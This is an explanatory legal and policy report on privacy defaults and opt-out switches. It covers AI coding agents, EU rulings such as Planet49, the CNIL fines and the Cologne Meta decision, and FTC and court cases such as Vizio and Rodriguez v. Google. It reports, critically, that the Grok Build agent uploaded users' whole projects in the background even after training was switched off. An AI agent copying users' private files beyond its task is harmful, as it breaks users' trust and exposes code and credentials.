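The difference is easy to put into numbers. Let o be the share of users who have turned a switch off, and c the share of the data flow that the switch really stops. The flow that remains is

1 − c × o.

In the example of a million users, 54% had opted out after two months. If the switch works (c = 1), 46% of the flow remains, but if it isn't connected to the upload (c = 0), all of it remains. Over the 60 days, a disconnected switch raises the total from about 35 million user-days of sharing to the full 60 million. The 300,000 projects that were spared by opting out during set-up in one version of the example would also be uploaded.

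Studies of defaults can estimate o but not c. Measuring c requires turning the switch off and checking what the agent sends, as cereblab did. If a vendor published only its opt-out rate, the figure could make a product look safer than it is, because a rate of 54% would be encouraging only if the switch stopped uploads.

An opt-out switch that works mostly fails to protect people who never think about it, since anyone who does can turn sharing off. A switch that doesn't stop the uploads fails careful users too, and may leave them worse off if they open a sensitive project because they believe sharing is off. Nobody has measured whether this happened with Grok Build or ZCode, but it is a natural mistake.

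A reminder or an active choice at sign-up could lead more people to refuse "Improve the model", but neither would have kept a project off xAI's servers. xAI stopped the uploads, at least on the accounts that people tested, by changing a setting on its own side. That protected users who had never heard of the problem, much as a protective default would have done from the start.

As far as outsiders can tell, both companies' training switches may have worked, and turning off "Improve the model" may have kept code out of training. But users could reasonably assume that opting out also stopped the uploads, particularly when the product had no visible setting for transmission. ZCode's indexing switch was more misleading. Z.ai blamed the uploads on codebase indexing, so users who turned off snapshot indexing had good reason to think the snapshots would stop.

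An accurate label can therefore still mislead users about where their data goes. The same problem arose in the jury verdict on Google's activity switch. Users cannot correct their false belief about the data by reading the settings more carefully, which is one argument for proposals that vendors disclose each data flow and let outsiders audit it.

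## When does European law accept a preset choice?

European law does not accept a preset choice as consent, but often accepts one when a company does not need consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Companies that want to train AI or show targeted advertising usually rely on consent or "legitimate interests". Consent requires an act by the user, so leaving a switch preset to "on" does not count. Under legitimate interests, a company can use data without asking if it passes a three-part test. People have a right to object, and a switch preset to "on" may be a lawful way to let them do so.

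The right to object is weaker than an unconditional opt-out. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by an Austrian privacy group, calls it "a right to an opt-out in specific cases". A person normally has to give reasons based on their situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. A company may still offer an unconditional opt-out because that helps it pass the legitimate-interest test.

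An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a company to get consent before storing information on a user's device or reading what is already there, unless it must do so to provide a service the user requested. The company cannot rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. Cookie banners exist because of this rule, and it may matter just as much for agents that read a user's disk.

### Planet49 and the ticked box

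Planet49, a German company, ran an online prize draw with two checkboxes. Entrants had to tick one box, which let other companies contact them with advertising. The other box was already ticked and let Planet49 set cookies that tracked their browsing for advertisers. Entrants could untick it and still take part. The federation of German consumer organisations sued, and a German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether leaving the box ticked amounted to consent.

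In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent to cookies. According to *Cookie consent clarity* (2019), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, the court reasoned that consent must be an "indication" of what someone wants, which requires active behaviour. A user may leave a tick in place because she agrees or because she never noticed the text, and the website's operator cannot tell which. Experiments with cookie banners support the court's doubt, since reversing the preset ticks reversed the result.

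Clicking the button to enter the draw did not count as consent to the cookies either. The court added that a website must tell users how long its cookies last and whether third parties can access them. It imposed no penalty, because its task was to interpret the law for the German court. According to a case note, *Planet49* (2020), the court also held that the rule on devices applies whether or not the information is personal data. The rule could therefore cover source code that names nobody.

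Anthropic's 2025 pop-up also combined a preset toggle with one "Accept" button for all the new terms. If Anthropic relied on consent to train on Europeans' chats, *Planet49* would be a strong argument that pressing "Accept" did not give that consent. If it relied on legitimate interests, the toggle would only have to let users object.

### The French fines

The French data protection authority, CNIL, has enforced the consent rule with large fines. CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) traces the fines to an action plan that began with guidelines in 2019. In December 2020, CNIL fined Google €100 million, partly for setting advertising cookies before users made a choice. A year later it fined Google another €150 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse.

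CNIL imposed the largest of these fines, €325 million, on Google on 1 September 2025. Its *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025) describes two breaches, found after a complaint from noyb and inspections in 2022 and 2023. Google had shown advertisements in the form of emails in Gmail's "Promotions" and "Social" tabs without users' consent. It had also set cookies without valid consent when people created a Google account. New users clicked to make a choice at sign-up, as consent requires, but their consent was invalid because Google steered them towards personalised advertising and did not make clear that they had to accept advertising cookies of some kind to get an account.

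In setting the amount, CNIL considered the 74 million accounts affected and the 53 million users who had seen the advertisements, according to Lewis Silkin's *When the cookie crumbles* (2025). It also considered Google's central position in online advertising. CNIL fined Google LLC €200 million and Google Ireland €125 million, according to a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators coordinate their work. Google had six months to correct both practices or pay €100,000 per day of delay.

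CNIL fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million at the same time. Shein's website had kept setting and reading cookies after visitors clicked "Refuse all". The parallel with Grok Build is imperfect because Shein presented its button as a way to stop the cookies, whereas the "Improve the model" setting was never presented as a way to stop uploads.

### TikTok and data protection by default

Under Article 25 of the GDPR, a company may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose, unless the user chooses otherwise. This limits how much data it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. In particular, a person's data must not become visible to an unlimited number of people unless that person acts.

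TikTok's settings for children broke that last requirement. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2023) examined how the app handled children's data between 31 July and 31 December 2020. TikTok made children's accounts public by default, so anyone could view what the children posted (Law Society of Ireland, *Watchdog hands TikTok fine of €345 million*, 2023). Two other national regulators objected to the Irish draft decision, and the EDPB settled the dispute with a binding ruling. The Irish regulator then fined TikTok €345 million and gave it three months to comply.

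More than half of the fine, €180 million, was for poor explanations, according to IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data*. The remaining €165 million was for all the other breaches, including the default. TikTok had told children that "everyone" or "anyone" could see a public account, without making clear whether this meant TikTok's users or the whole internet.

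The decision is clear about children's accounts that anyone can see, but it gives less guidance on adults' private data going to a single company. A vendor could argue that an "on" setting complies with Article 25 because its purpose is to train a model and training needs the data. The obvious objection is that a company could then justify almost any default by defining its purpose broadly enough.

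### A feed choice that did not last

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram had one, but the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom argued that Meta had made it hard to reach. According to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the group also complained that the apps restored the profiled feed at the start of every session and when users moved between sections.

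The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025, in a fast-track case timed for that month's Dutch elections. It found that Meta had broken the rules on access to feed options and on the feed without profiling. It also held that automatically undoing a user's choice of feed was a prohibited dark pattern, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*. The court ordered Meta to preserve each user's choice and make it easy to access. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and carried a penalty for disobeying of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

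Meta appealed and obtained a suspension until the end of 2025. It said it made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the limit to €10 million, because the lower one gave Meta too little incentive to comply. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

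The appeal judges did not decide whether Meta had broken the law. Meta had withdrawn its arguments on that question and said it would contest the finding in full proceedings. The judges rejected a complaint that the small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram was too obscure a way to reach the other feed, reasoning that people commonly recognise it as a drop-down menu. They did not address the features users lose when they choose a feed without profiling, because Bits of Freedom had made no claim about them. Google's decision to tie Gemini's browser tasks to "Keep activity" raises a similar question about lost features.

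Neither order changed the default, so Meta can still show the profiled feed to everyone who makes no choice. The ruling helps only people who opt out, because their choice now lasts.

### The Cologne ruling in Meta's favour

In April 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts and on their interactions with its AI. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency injunction against the use of the public posts. The court refused on 23 May, in a judgment the association has published.

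The court applied the three-part test for legitimate interests. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the people affected must not outweigh that interest. On the first part, the court noted that commercial interests can qualify and that in December 2024 the EDPB had accepted AI training as a possible legitimate interest. Meta had also described a concrete aim, an assistant adapted to regional customs.

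On necessity, Verbraucherzentrale NRW suggested that Meta could use anonymised or artificial data, or only people's interactions with its AI. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative to the posts. Meta had the burden of proof, but in urgent proceedings it only had to show that its account was more likely true than not.

In balancing the two sides, the court considered what users could expect and how much the training would affect them. Anyone could already read the posts or find them through search engines, and Meta had taken steps to remove identifying details. Meta notified users by email and in its apps, and gave them about six weeks to make their posts private or to leave them public and object to training. The court considered the objection form simple enough for an average user and accepted sworn evidence that it worked, apart from the usual error rate.

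Meta first announced its training plans in June 2024, so the court held that people who posted after 26 June that year should have expected this use. It found no such expectation for older posts, and relied more on the opt-out there. The judges also took into account the EU's stated aim of leading in trustworthy AI.

The court thought it more likely than not that the opt-out would be effective in practice. But it considered whether an average user could object rather than how many would. It acknowledged that ordinary users could hardly judge the technical questions behind the choice, but said anyone still in doubt was free to object. Research on defaults suggests that people in doubt usually do nothing. Grosse and Ebert found that few of the British chatbot users they surveyed knew they could opt out of training, though Meta's emails may have informed people better.

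The ruling also has limits that matter for agents. Verbraucherzentrale NRW left interactions with Meta's AI out of its application, so the court did not rule on training with chats. If a user posts about someone else, that person cannot use the opt-out. The court accepted this gap because it judged the effect on them to be fairly small.

The least secure part of the judgment is its treatment of sensitive data, such as information about health. The GDPR bans the use of such data unless an exception applies. The CJEU had held that when a company collects a dataset as a whole, a single sensitive item brings the entire set under the ban. One exception covers sensitive details that people publish about themselves, but not those that others post about them. For details posted by others, the Cologne court drew on a case about search engines and held that the ban takes effect only when the person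 asks for removal. heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes that the judges were not entirely sure of this. They said that full proceedings might require referring the question to the CJEU.

Lawyers and regulators disagreed about the case. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, called the dismissal convincing. Before the ruling, Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) reported that consumer groups saw no valid legal basis for the training and that Hamburg's data protection commissioner wanted to stop it for at least three months. At the hearing, the commissioner accepted much of Meta's case but distinguished improving an existing service from building a separate AI model that anyone can use, which users had less reason to expect. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, did not prohibit the training but told Meta to report on its safeguards in October 2025. The judgment is final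 only for the urgent proceedings, so the parties can still bring a full case, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its Article 88c would recognise legitimate interests as a basis for developing and operating AI. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued for adopting the provision. Member states at first wanted to drop it, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described their April 2026 draft as settling the matter.

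On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that includes a version of the article. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that companies could train AI on personal data without consent where this serves their legitimate interests, and people would keep the right to object.

How much the article would change depends on whether companies still have to pass the balancing test. If they do, it would mainly make the Cologne court's approach more secure across the EU. noyb reads the text as presuming that AI companies' interests prevail. On that reading, the article would also cover old private chats, which the Cologne court never considered. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes the change more cautiously, as clarifying the legal ground and the need for safeguards. The two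 critical accounts differ on Germany. noyb lists it among the supporters, while Rudl reports that it voted with Austria and Estonia against the Council's overall position.

The Commission had also proposed letting people set a tracking choice once, for example in their browser, and requiring websites to respect it for at least six months. Most participants in the study by Farronato and colleagues preferred this kind of control. The Council rejected the idea. It would instead add audience measurement and device security to the list of purposes that need no consent, and stop websites from asking again for four months after a user accepts or refuses. The longer list might also cover some of the usage statistics that agents send.

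None of this is law yet. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments tabled in the European Parliament. Parliament cannot begin negotiating a final text with the Council until it has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations. A companion directive would amend the ePrivacy Directive. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

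The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban dark patterns, and the wider package could bring fines of up to 6% of global turnover for cross-border abuses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The ban could matter most for vendors that rely on legitimate interests. Because these vendors do not need consent, *Planet49* does not cover their preset toggles, but a ban on manipulative design might. The proposal targets false claims that a product has almost sold out, which are plainly deceptive. It is less clear whether an accurately labelled toggle preset to "on" would count as manipulative. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

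### An agent that uploads private files

Suppose a user in the EU tells a coding agent to reply "OK", and the agent uploads her whole project, as Grok Build did in cereblab's test. The vendor would first have to satisfy the rule on devices. If an agent sends a file because it needs the text for a task, the exception for requested services probably applies. But no agent needs a copy of the whole project to reply "OK", so the vendor would probably need consent. A vendor whose agent uploads in the background without asking has even less claim to consent than Planet49, which at least showed users a ticked box.

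The GDPR is likely to apply as well, because git records the name and email address of whoever made each change. The vendor could argue that it has a legitimate interest in improving its product, but it would struggle to show that it needs whole projects when cereblab saw no such uploads from Claude Code or Codex. The facts that favoured Meta in Cologne are also largely missing:

| What the Cologne court considered | Meta's public posts | Grok Build and ZCode uploads |
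| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could already see the data | Anyone, including through search engines | Often only the user and her colleagues |
| Notice | Emails and in-app messages, about six weeks to object | cereblab found none in the quick-start material; ZCode's privacy policy did not mention background copies of whole projects |
| Opt-out | The court accepted that it worked | The privacy switches users would try first did not stop the uploads |
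| Sensitive details | Users had often published their own | Private files, possibly about other people |

Training on ordinary chats by default, with clear notice and a working opt-out, would be much easier to defend. But the chats are still private, and users may tell an agent things they would never post on Facebook.

The Amsterdam judgment would be of limited use to someone whose agent turned training back on after an update. The situation would resemble the one with Meta's feed, but the court applied rules about feeds on online platforms, so the user would probably have to rely on the GDPR instead.

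European courts do not appear to have decided several points that would matter in a case about an agent:

- The rule on devices may or may not apply when a user installs a program herself and lets it read a folder. A vendor could say that she gave it access, while she could answer that she allowed it to work on the files, not to copy them all.
- Legitimate interests may not stretch to training on private chats and files.
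- Article 25 might forbid a training switch that starts at "on" for adults. The TikTok decision came from a regulator and concerned children.
- A person whose medical record is in someone else's folder may have to object before the ban on using sensitive data protects her. The Cologne court's answer was provisional and concerned public posts, which she at least had some chance of finding.
- A switch that stops training but leaves uploads and storage running may not be an adequate way to object.

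## When does American law treat a default as deceptive or unfair?

American law usually lets a company collect data by default as long as it does not mislead people about it. No general federal law requires companies to get consent first, as European law does for tracking cookies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal rule, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A default can break this rule if the company describes it misleadingly or if the default causes serious harm that people cannot reasonably avoid. Many states also give people a right to opt out of certain uses of their data, and some restrict designs that make opting out difficult.

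*Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (Zimmeck, 2026) sets out the FTC's tests for deception and unfairness. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and to affect that consumer's decision about the product. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Both tests concern ordinary consumers, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that any particular person read a promise and relied on it.

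Research on defaults is most relevant to whether people can reasonably avoid a harm, because a company can argue that users could have switched the feature off, even if few people ever look for the setting.

### Vizio's televisions

Vizio had sold more than 11 million internet-connected televisions by 2017. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017), filed jointly with New Jersey officials, describes tracking software that Vizio turned on by default from February 2014. The software sampled pixels from the screen and sent them to Vizio's servers, which matched them to a database of programmes and advertisements. This gave Vizio a second-by-second record of what each household watched, whether from cable, a DVD or an aerial. Vizio kept the records indefinitely and supplied them to other companies, which from March 2016 used them to target advertising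 on people's other devices.

Vizio called the tracking setting "Smart Interactivity" and described it as "Enables program offers and suggestions". Most of the televisions had shown no such suggestions for more than two years. People who bought new sets from August 2014 got no on-screen notice of the tracking. Vizio also installed the tracking software remotely on older sets, whose owners saw a message that Smart Interactivity was now on and that they could disable it in the settings menu. The message disappeared after a minute and did not mention viewing data. Some owners learned about the tracking only from a news article in November 2015.

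The FTC accused Vizio of deception for using that description to hide the collection and for offering suggestions it did not provide. It also alleged that the tracking itself was unfair, a claim that matters more for defaults because it did not depend on a false statement. According to the FTC, people could not reasonably avoid the tracking, even though Vizio had told some of them where to turn the feature off.

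Vizio settled for $2.2 million, or about 20 cents per television, so no court ruled on the unfairness claim. According to the FTC's announcement, the settlement also required Vizio to delete data collected before March 2016 and get people's express consent in future. Morning Consult's *Vizio Settles With FTC in Precedent-Setting Smart TV Privacy Lawsuit* (2017) quotes the FTC's acting chair, Maureen Ohlhausen, as noting that the case was the first to treat an individual's television viewing as sensitive information.

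Vizio replied that it had never paired viewing data with names and that the case concerned only the use of data in aggregate, according to Next TV's *Vizio Settles Smart TV Data Collection Complaint*. The complaint partly supports the claim about names, since Vizio's contracts barred other companies from identifying households by name. The claim about aggregate data is hard to reconcile with the FTC's description of reports on individual televisions and advertising aimed at particular consumers.

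### Everalbum's models and Fortnite's chat

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and it turned on face recognition by default for everyone using the mobile app. In May 2018 it began letting users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union choose whether to use face recognition. For everyone else, it stayed on until April 2019, and they could not turn it off. The FTC alleged that for about the last nine months before April 2019, Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they activated it.

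Everalbum also developed its technology by combining millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets. It used some of the results to build face recognition services that it sold to businesses, though it did not give those customers the photos. It had promised to delete users' photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it deleted none of those photos until at least October 2019.

The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The terms the FTC announced included no payment, but losing a model could cost an AI company far more than a modest fine. The order went further than an opt-out like Anthropic's, which leaves finished models unchanged.

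Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, had live voice and text chat on by default while it matched children and teenagers with strangers. According to the FTC, players were bullied, threatened and harassed. Epic's employees had urged the company as early as 2017 to make voice chat opt-in. Epic later added a button to turn voice chat off, but the FTC alleged that it was hard to find.

In 2022 Epic agreed to keep chat off for children and teenagers unless a parent, or the teenager, turned it on. The FTC called the provision the first of its kind. The order changed the setting even for families who would never have opened the menu, which an off button that was easier to find would not have done.

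Epic also agreed to pay $520 million. Of that, $245 million was for refunds over confusing purchase buttons and other billing practices. The other $275 million was a penalty for breaking a federal rule that requires parental consent before a company collects personal information from children under 13. Neither payment was for the chat default, which the FTC challenged separately as an unfair practice. Adults who use coding agents have no equivalent of the children's rule.

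### Google's activity switch

*Rodriguez v. Google* is the closest American case to an agent whose privacy switch doesn't stop all data collection. It concerned people who had turned off a Google account setting covering their activity on websites, apps and devices that use Google services. Google still received data from other companies' apps, through analytics code that developers had built in. It removed the link between the data and the user's account, then used the data commercially, including to show advertisers that their advertisements worked.

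Google argued that users had agreed to this because its settings page said they could control what was saved "in your Google Account", and Google kept this data outside the account. The jury rejected that defence, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026). Judge Richard Seeborg suggested that the jury did so because users could have understood Google's practice only by inferring it from what the page left out.

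The jury had evidence of how people understood the switch. In a survey Google commissioned, participants expected turning it off to stop their activity from being saved. Google employees had written that the wording gave users a "false sense of security" and called it "very deceptive". One juror said afterwards that the jury had tried to think like "an average user", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*.

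On 3 September 2025 the jury awarded $425,651,947 against Google for invasion of privacy and intrusion upon seclusion, a related claim about highly offensive intrusions into private matters. The case covered about 98 million smartphones from July 2016 to September 2024, according to the Associated Press (2025). The jury found no violation of California's computer data access law, which could have led to much higher damages. It awarded no punitive damages because it found insufficient proof of "malice, oppression or fraud", according to MLex, a legal news service.

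### The rulings after the verdict

The users then asked Seeborg to stop Google from collecting data while the switch was off, and to make it delete the data it already had and any models built with it. He refused in January 2026. In his view, Google's violation was what it had told people, and collecting the data was not illegal in itself. Google had since added a statement to its settings page that "regardless of these settings" it can collect and use data not associated with a user's account. Seeborg thought this was enough to fix the core problem.

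He also held that the damages had already compensated users for Google's continued use of the old data. Everalbum had to destroy its models under a settlement, but Google kept its models after losing at trial. A vendor that misdescribes a training switch can't be sure which outcome it will face.

In late August, Seeborg rejected Google's request to overturn the verdict and the users' request for a new trial, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). Google had pointed to an appeal ruling that cleared Microsoft over similar analytics. According to a short account in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026), Seeborg answered that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading people, whereas Google had told users that it would not collect the data.

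Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026). The appeals court could still overturn the verdict. One of the main issues may be whether pseudonymous data can support a claim of highly offensive conduct.

### What the data was worth to Google

The award comes to about $4.34 per phone for roughly eight years of collection. Seeborg also awarded the users' lawyers $146.8 million, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. If the lawyers' money comes out of the users' award, about $2.85 per phone remains before other costs.

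The users estimated that Google had made $2.36 billion in profit from the data, or about $24 per phone, and asked Seeborg to make Google hand it over. Seeborg found the estimate poorly supported. If it was right, the jury's award took only 18% of the profit, and Google still gained by breaking its promise.

The users' expert had started with Google's advertising revenue and counted the share Google attributed to "conversion measurement". A conversion is a result the advertiser wants, such as someone downloading its app. Google's expert explained that if an advertiser spends $100 and $55 of that leads to downloads, Google attributes 55% of the revenue to conversion measurement. The advertiser has already spent the $55 before anyone measures the result, so the figure does not show how much revenue the measurement produced.

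Seeborg said the proper comparison was between what advertisers spent after seeing results based on this data and what they would have spent without it. That difference may be modest. Google's expert testified that about 80% of advertisers used outside services to check their results, although the two sides disagreed about whether those services would work without the same data. Seeborg thought the jury had probably put Google's profit below $425 million, in which case the award took all of that profit.

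The table compares the four cases. Only *Rodriguez* went to trial.

| Case | Payment | Payment per device | Other consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vizio | $2.2 million | $0.20 | Delete older data; get express consent |
| Everalbum | None announced | None | Delete models built with users' photos; get express consent |
| Epic Games, privacy case | $275 million, for breaking the children's privacy rule | Number of affected children unknown | Keep chat off by default for children and teenagers |
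| *Rodriguez v. Google* | $425.7 million, under appeal | $4.34 | No injunction; Google rewrote its settings page |

Even the larger payments are small per person affected, and they came years after the collection began. They would deter a vendor only if the data was worth little to it or it thought it had a good chance of being caught.

### When a switch governs only training

Grok Build's "Improve the model" switch raises much the same problem as Google's, because the agent kept uploading whole projects after a user had turned the switch off.

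xAI would have a better argument than Google about the wording. "Improve the model" refers to training, while Google described its setting as covering activity from sites and apps and presented it as a privacy control. The users' case would be stronger on the data itself. Google collected pseudonymous app data, and the lead plaintiff, Anibal Rodriguez, testified that some of it, from a shopping app, was "not a big deal". Grok Build sent private source code and its history, with any passwords it contained.

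A court would want to know how ordinary users understand such a switch. A vendor or researcher could find out by showing people the settings screen and asking what they think happens to their files when the switch is off. The survey in *Rodriguez* did roughly this for Google's setting, but nobody appears to have published a similar survey for a coding agent.

Seeborg's January order also shows that a vendor might have to change very little. The vendor could keep uploading projects and prominently disclose that it does so regardless of the training setting. That would remove much of the deception, but research on defaults suggests that most users would leave their settings alone, and the disclosure would make clear that changing the training setting would not stop the uploads anyway. The vendor could therefore comply with the law on deception and still receive almost as much data as before.

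The FTC's unfairness test could cover more cases. A user cannot reasonably avoid an upload that happens in her first session, before she has had a realistic chance to find the setting. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury, which would be easier for leaked credentials than for ordinary code. No American court or regulator appears to have decided such a case against the maker of a coding agent.

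### The FTC's 2024 warning and its narrower approach since

In February 2024, the FTC warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using customers' data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The agency cited as precedent its case nearly two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme.

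The warning does not clearly apply to the recent changes at Anthropic and GitHub. Anthropic presented its new terms in a pop-up, and GitHub announced its change about a month before it took effect. Critics can object that Anthropic preset the toggle to "On", but Anthropic did not change its terms secretly. The warning applies more clearly to a vendor that rewrites an old promise in its privacy policy and then trains on data it collected under that promise.

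The warning was also never a binding rule, and the FTC's leadership has changed. Gizmodo reports that in March 2025 the agency deleted more than 300 posts from its website, most written under its previous chair, Lina Khan. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders so that they would not "unduly burden AI innovation".

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the original complaint rested on the possibility that customers would use the tool to write fake reviews. It also reports that the agency has kept bringing cases over false claims. One was against companies that sold advertising supposedly based on conversations that people's smart devices picked up with their consent. According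 to the FTC, the service did not listen to anyone, and the companies were reselling email lists. A media company agreed to pay $880,000 and two smaller firms $25,000 each.

A deception claim over a false statement about what a privacy switch does would fit this approach well. An unfairness claim like the one against Vizio is less certain. The Rytr decision does not rule it out, because that case concerned what customers might do with a tool, not what the company did with their data. But vendors can cite the Action Plan to argue against broad claims, and perhaps against orders to delete models.

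In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy on AI companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed aims. DiResta explains that a company could avoid deceiving people by disclosing such an aim, but only if the disclosure were clear and conspicuous. Fine print or a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The proposal concerns the accuracy of answers, but the same reasoning would count against a vendor that mentioned project uploads only in its privacy policy.

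### State rules on opting out

State privacy laws do not generally ban sharing personal data by default, but some regulate how people opt out. Under California's law, agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. The state's regulations also require symmetry, meaning the more private option must not take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one.

The California Privacy Protection Agency applied this rule to the carmaker Honda in March 2025. Honda's website let visitors accept advertising cookies in one step but required two to turn them off. The agency fined Honda $632,500 for this and other violations, including asking people for more personal information than it needed to process their opt-outs. In May 2025 it fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because the company's opt-out mechanism was broken for 40 days. The agency held Todd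 Snyder responsible even though an outside company supplied its privacy software.

These cases address two faults that matter in agents: an off switch that is harder to use than the on switch, and an off switch that does not work. They do not address users who do not pay attention to the setting. California's symmetry rule would have required Honda to remove a click, but not to turn cookies off by default.

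### A privacy signal that is already on

A browser can send websites a universal opt-out signal, such as Global Privacy Control, so that its user does not have to opt out site by site. The signal means that the user does not want the site to sell or share their personal information, or to use it for targeted advertising. Most of the newer state privacy laws require companies to obey such signals, but the states disagree about whether a signal that the browser sends by default counts as the user's choice.

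An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed partly because of this dispute. In 2010 the FTC recommended a browser setting that would let people refuse targeted advertising everywhere. Microsoft later announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn on Do Not Track by default. An advertising industry group told its members they did not have to honour a signal set by a browser's maker. Mozilla left the signal off by default in Firefox because it thought the choice belonged to "the person behind the keyboard". Roy Fielding, an editor of the Do Not Track standard, wrote a change that made the widely used Apache web server ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Apache's developers reversed the change a few weeks later.

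No law required websites to obey Do Not Track. A California law that took effect in 2014 only made them disclose how they responded, so most disclosed that they ignored it. The newer signals have legal force, so their default setting matters more.

Colorado's rules do not allow a browser or other tool that comes pre-installed on a device to send the opt-out signal by default. The law requires a user's "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice", and the rules do not count merely using the browser supplied with a computer as one. Privacy software that people install themselves is exempt, so the same browser may send the signal by default if a person downloads it but not if it came with the machine. California takes a broader view and lets people make the choice by using a product designed for privacy. By 2027 browsers must also offer Californians a setting for sending the signal.

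Zimmeck argues that the test should be what people reasonably expect from a product, not how it reached their device. Apple advertises its Safari browser as protecting privacy, so he thinks someone who chooses an Apple product has already chosen that protection. He would not extend this reasoning to a browser whose maker depends on collecting data and has made no privacy promises. He also argues that Colorado's rule could force Apple to break federal law, because Apple would be deceiving customers if it promised privacy and then left the signal off.

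The argument from expectations is reasonable, but the claimed conflict with federal law is weaker. Apple could comply with both Colorado's rule and federal law by asking people when they first open Safari, or by making clear in its advertising that the signal is off until they turn it on. Buying an iPhone also doesn't show that someone wanted this particular setting, since people choose phones for many reasons. But Colorado's rule leaves out many people who would opt out if asked, because they never find the switch.

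Colorado's reasoning resembles the European court's in *Planet49*, because both hold that a preset option does not show what the user wants. The effect is the opposite, however, because without a valid choice, a user in Europe has not consented to tracking cookies, while a user in Colorado has not opted out of targeted advertising and the company may continue it.

The signal covers only targeted advertising and the selling and sharing of personal information, so it would not by itself stop an agent's vendor from storing a user's files or training its own models on them. Colorado's rule might apply to an agent that comes with a new phone and browses the web for the phone's owner. The agent might then have to ask the owner before refusing tracking on her behalf, while its vendor could still turn training on by default.

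## Do protective defaults reduce harm in practice?

Google and Microsoft have both reported far fewer break-ins among customers who got stronger login security by default, though neither published a comparison showing how much of the difference the default caused. For agents, much depends on the kind of protection. People approve nearly every action an agent asks about, so a default that relies on their approval stops little. Limits that the computer enforces work even when nobody is paying attention, but they interrupt ordinary tasks, and some users respond by switching off every safeguard at once.

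### Two-step login at Google

In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification for people who had not asked for it. Signing in to their accounts then required a second form of proof, such as a tap on a phone, so a stolen password was no longer enough. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people and had required two-step verification for more than 2 million YouTube creators. Compromised accounts among those users fell by 50%.

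Kim, a Google director, did not explain how the company calculated this figure. The post seems to compare the same users before and after enrolment, but 9to5Google quoted the company as saying the fall was "compared to those not enrolled". A before-and-after comparison would also reflect any change in how often criminals attacked Google accounts that year. A comparison with other users has a selection problem, because Google enrolled accounts that already had a suitable configuration, according to HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts* (2022). The owners of those accounts may have been more careful about security even before they were enrolled.

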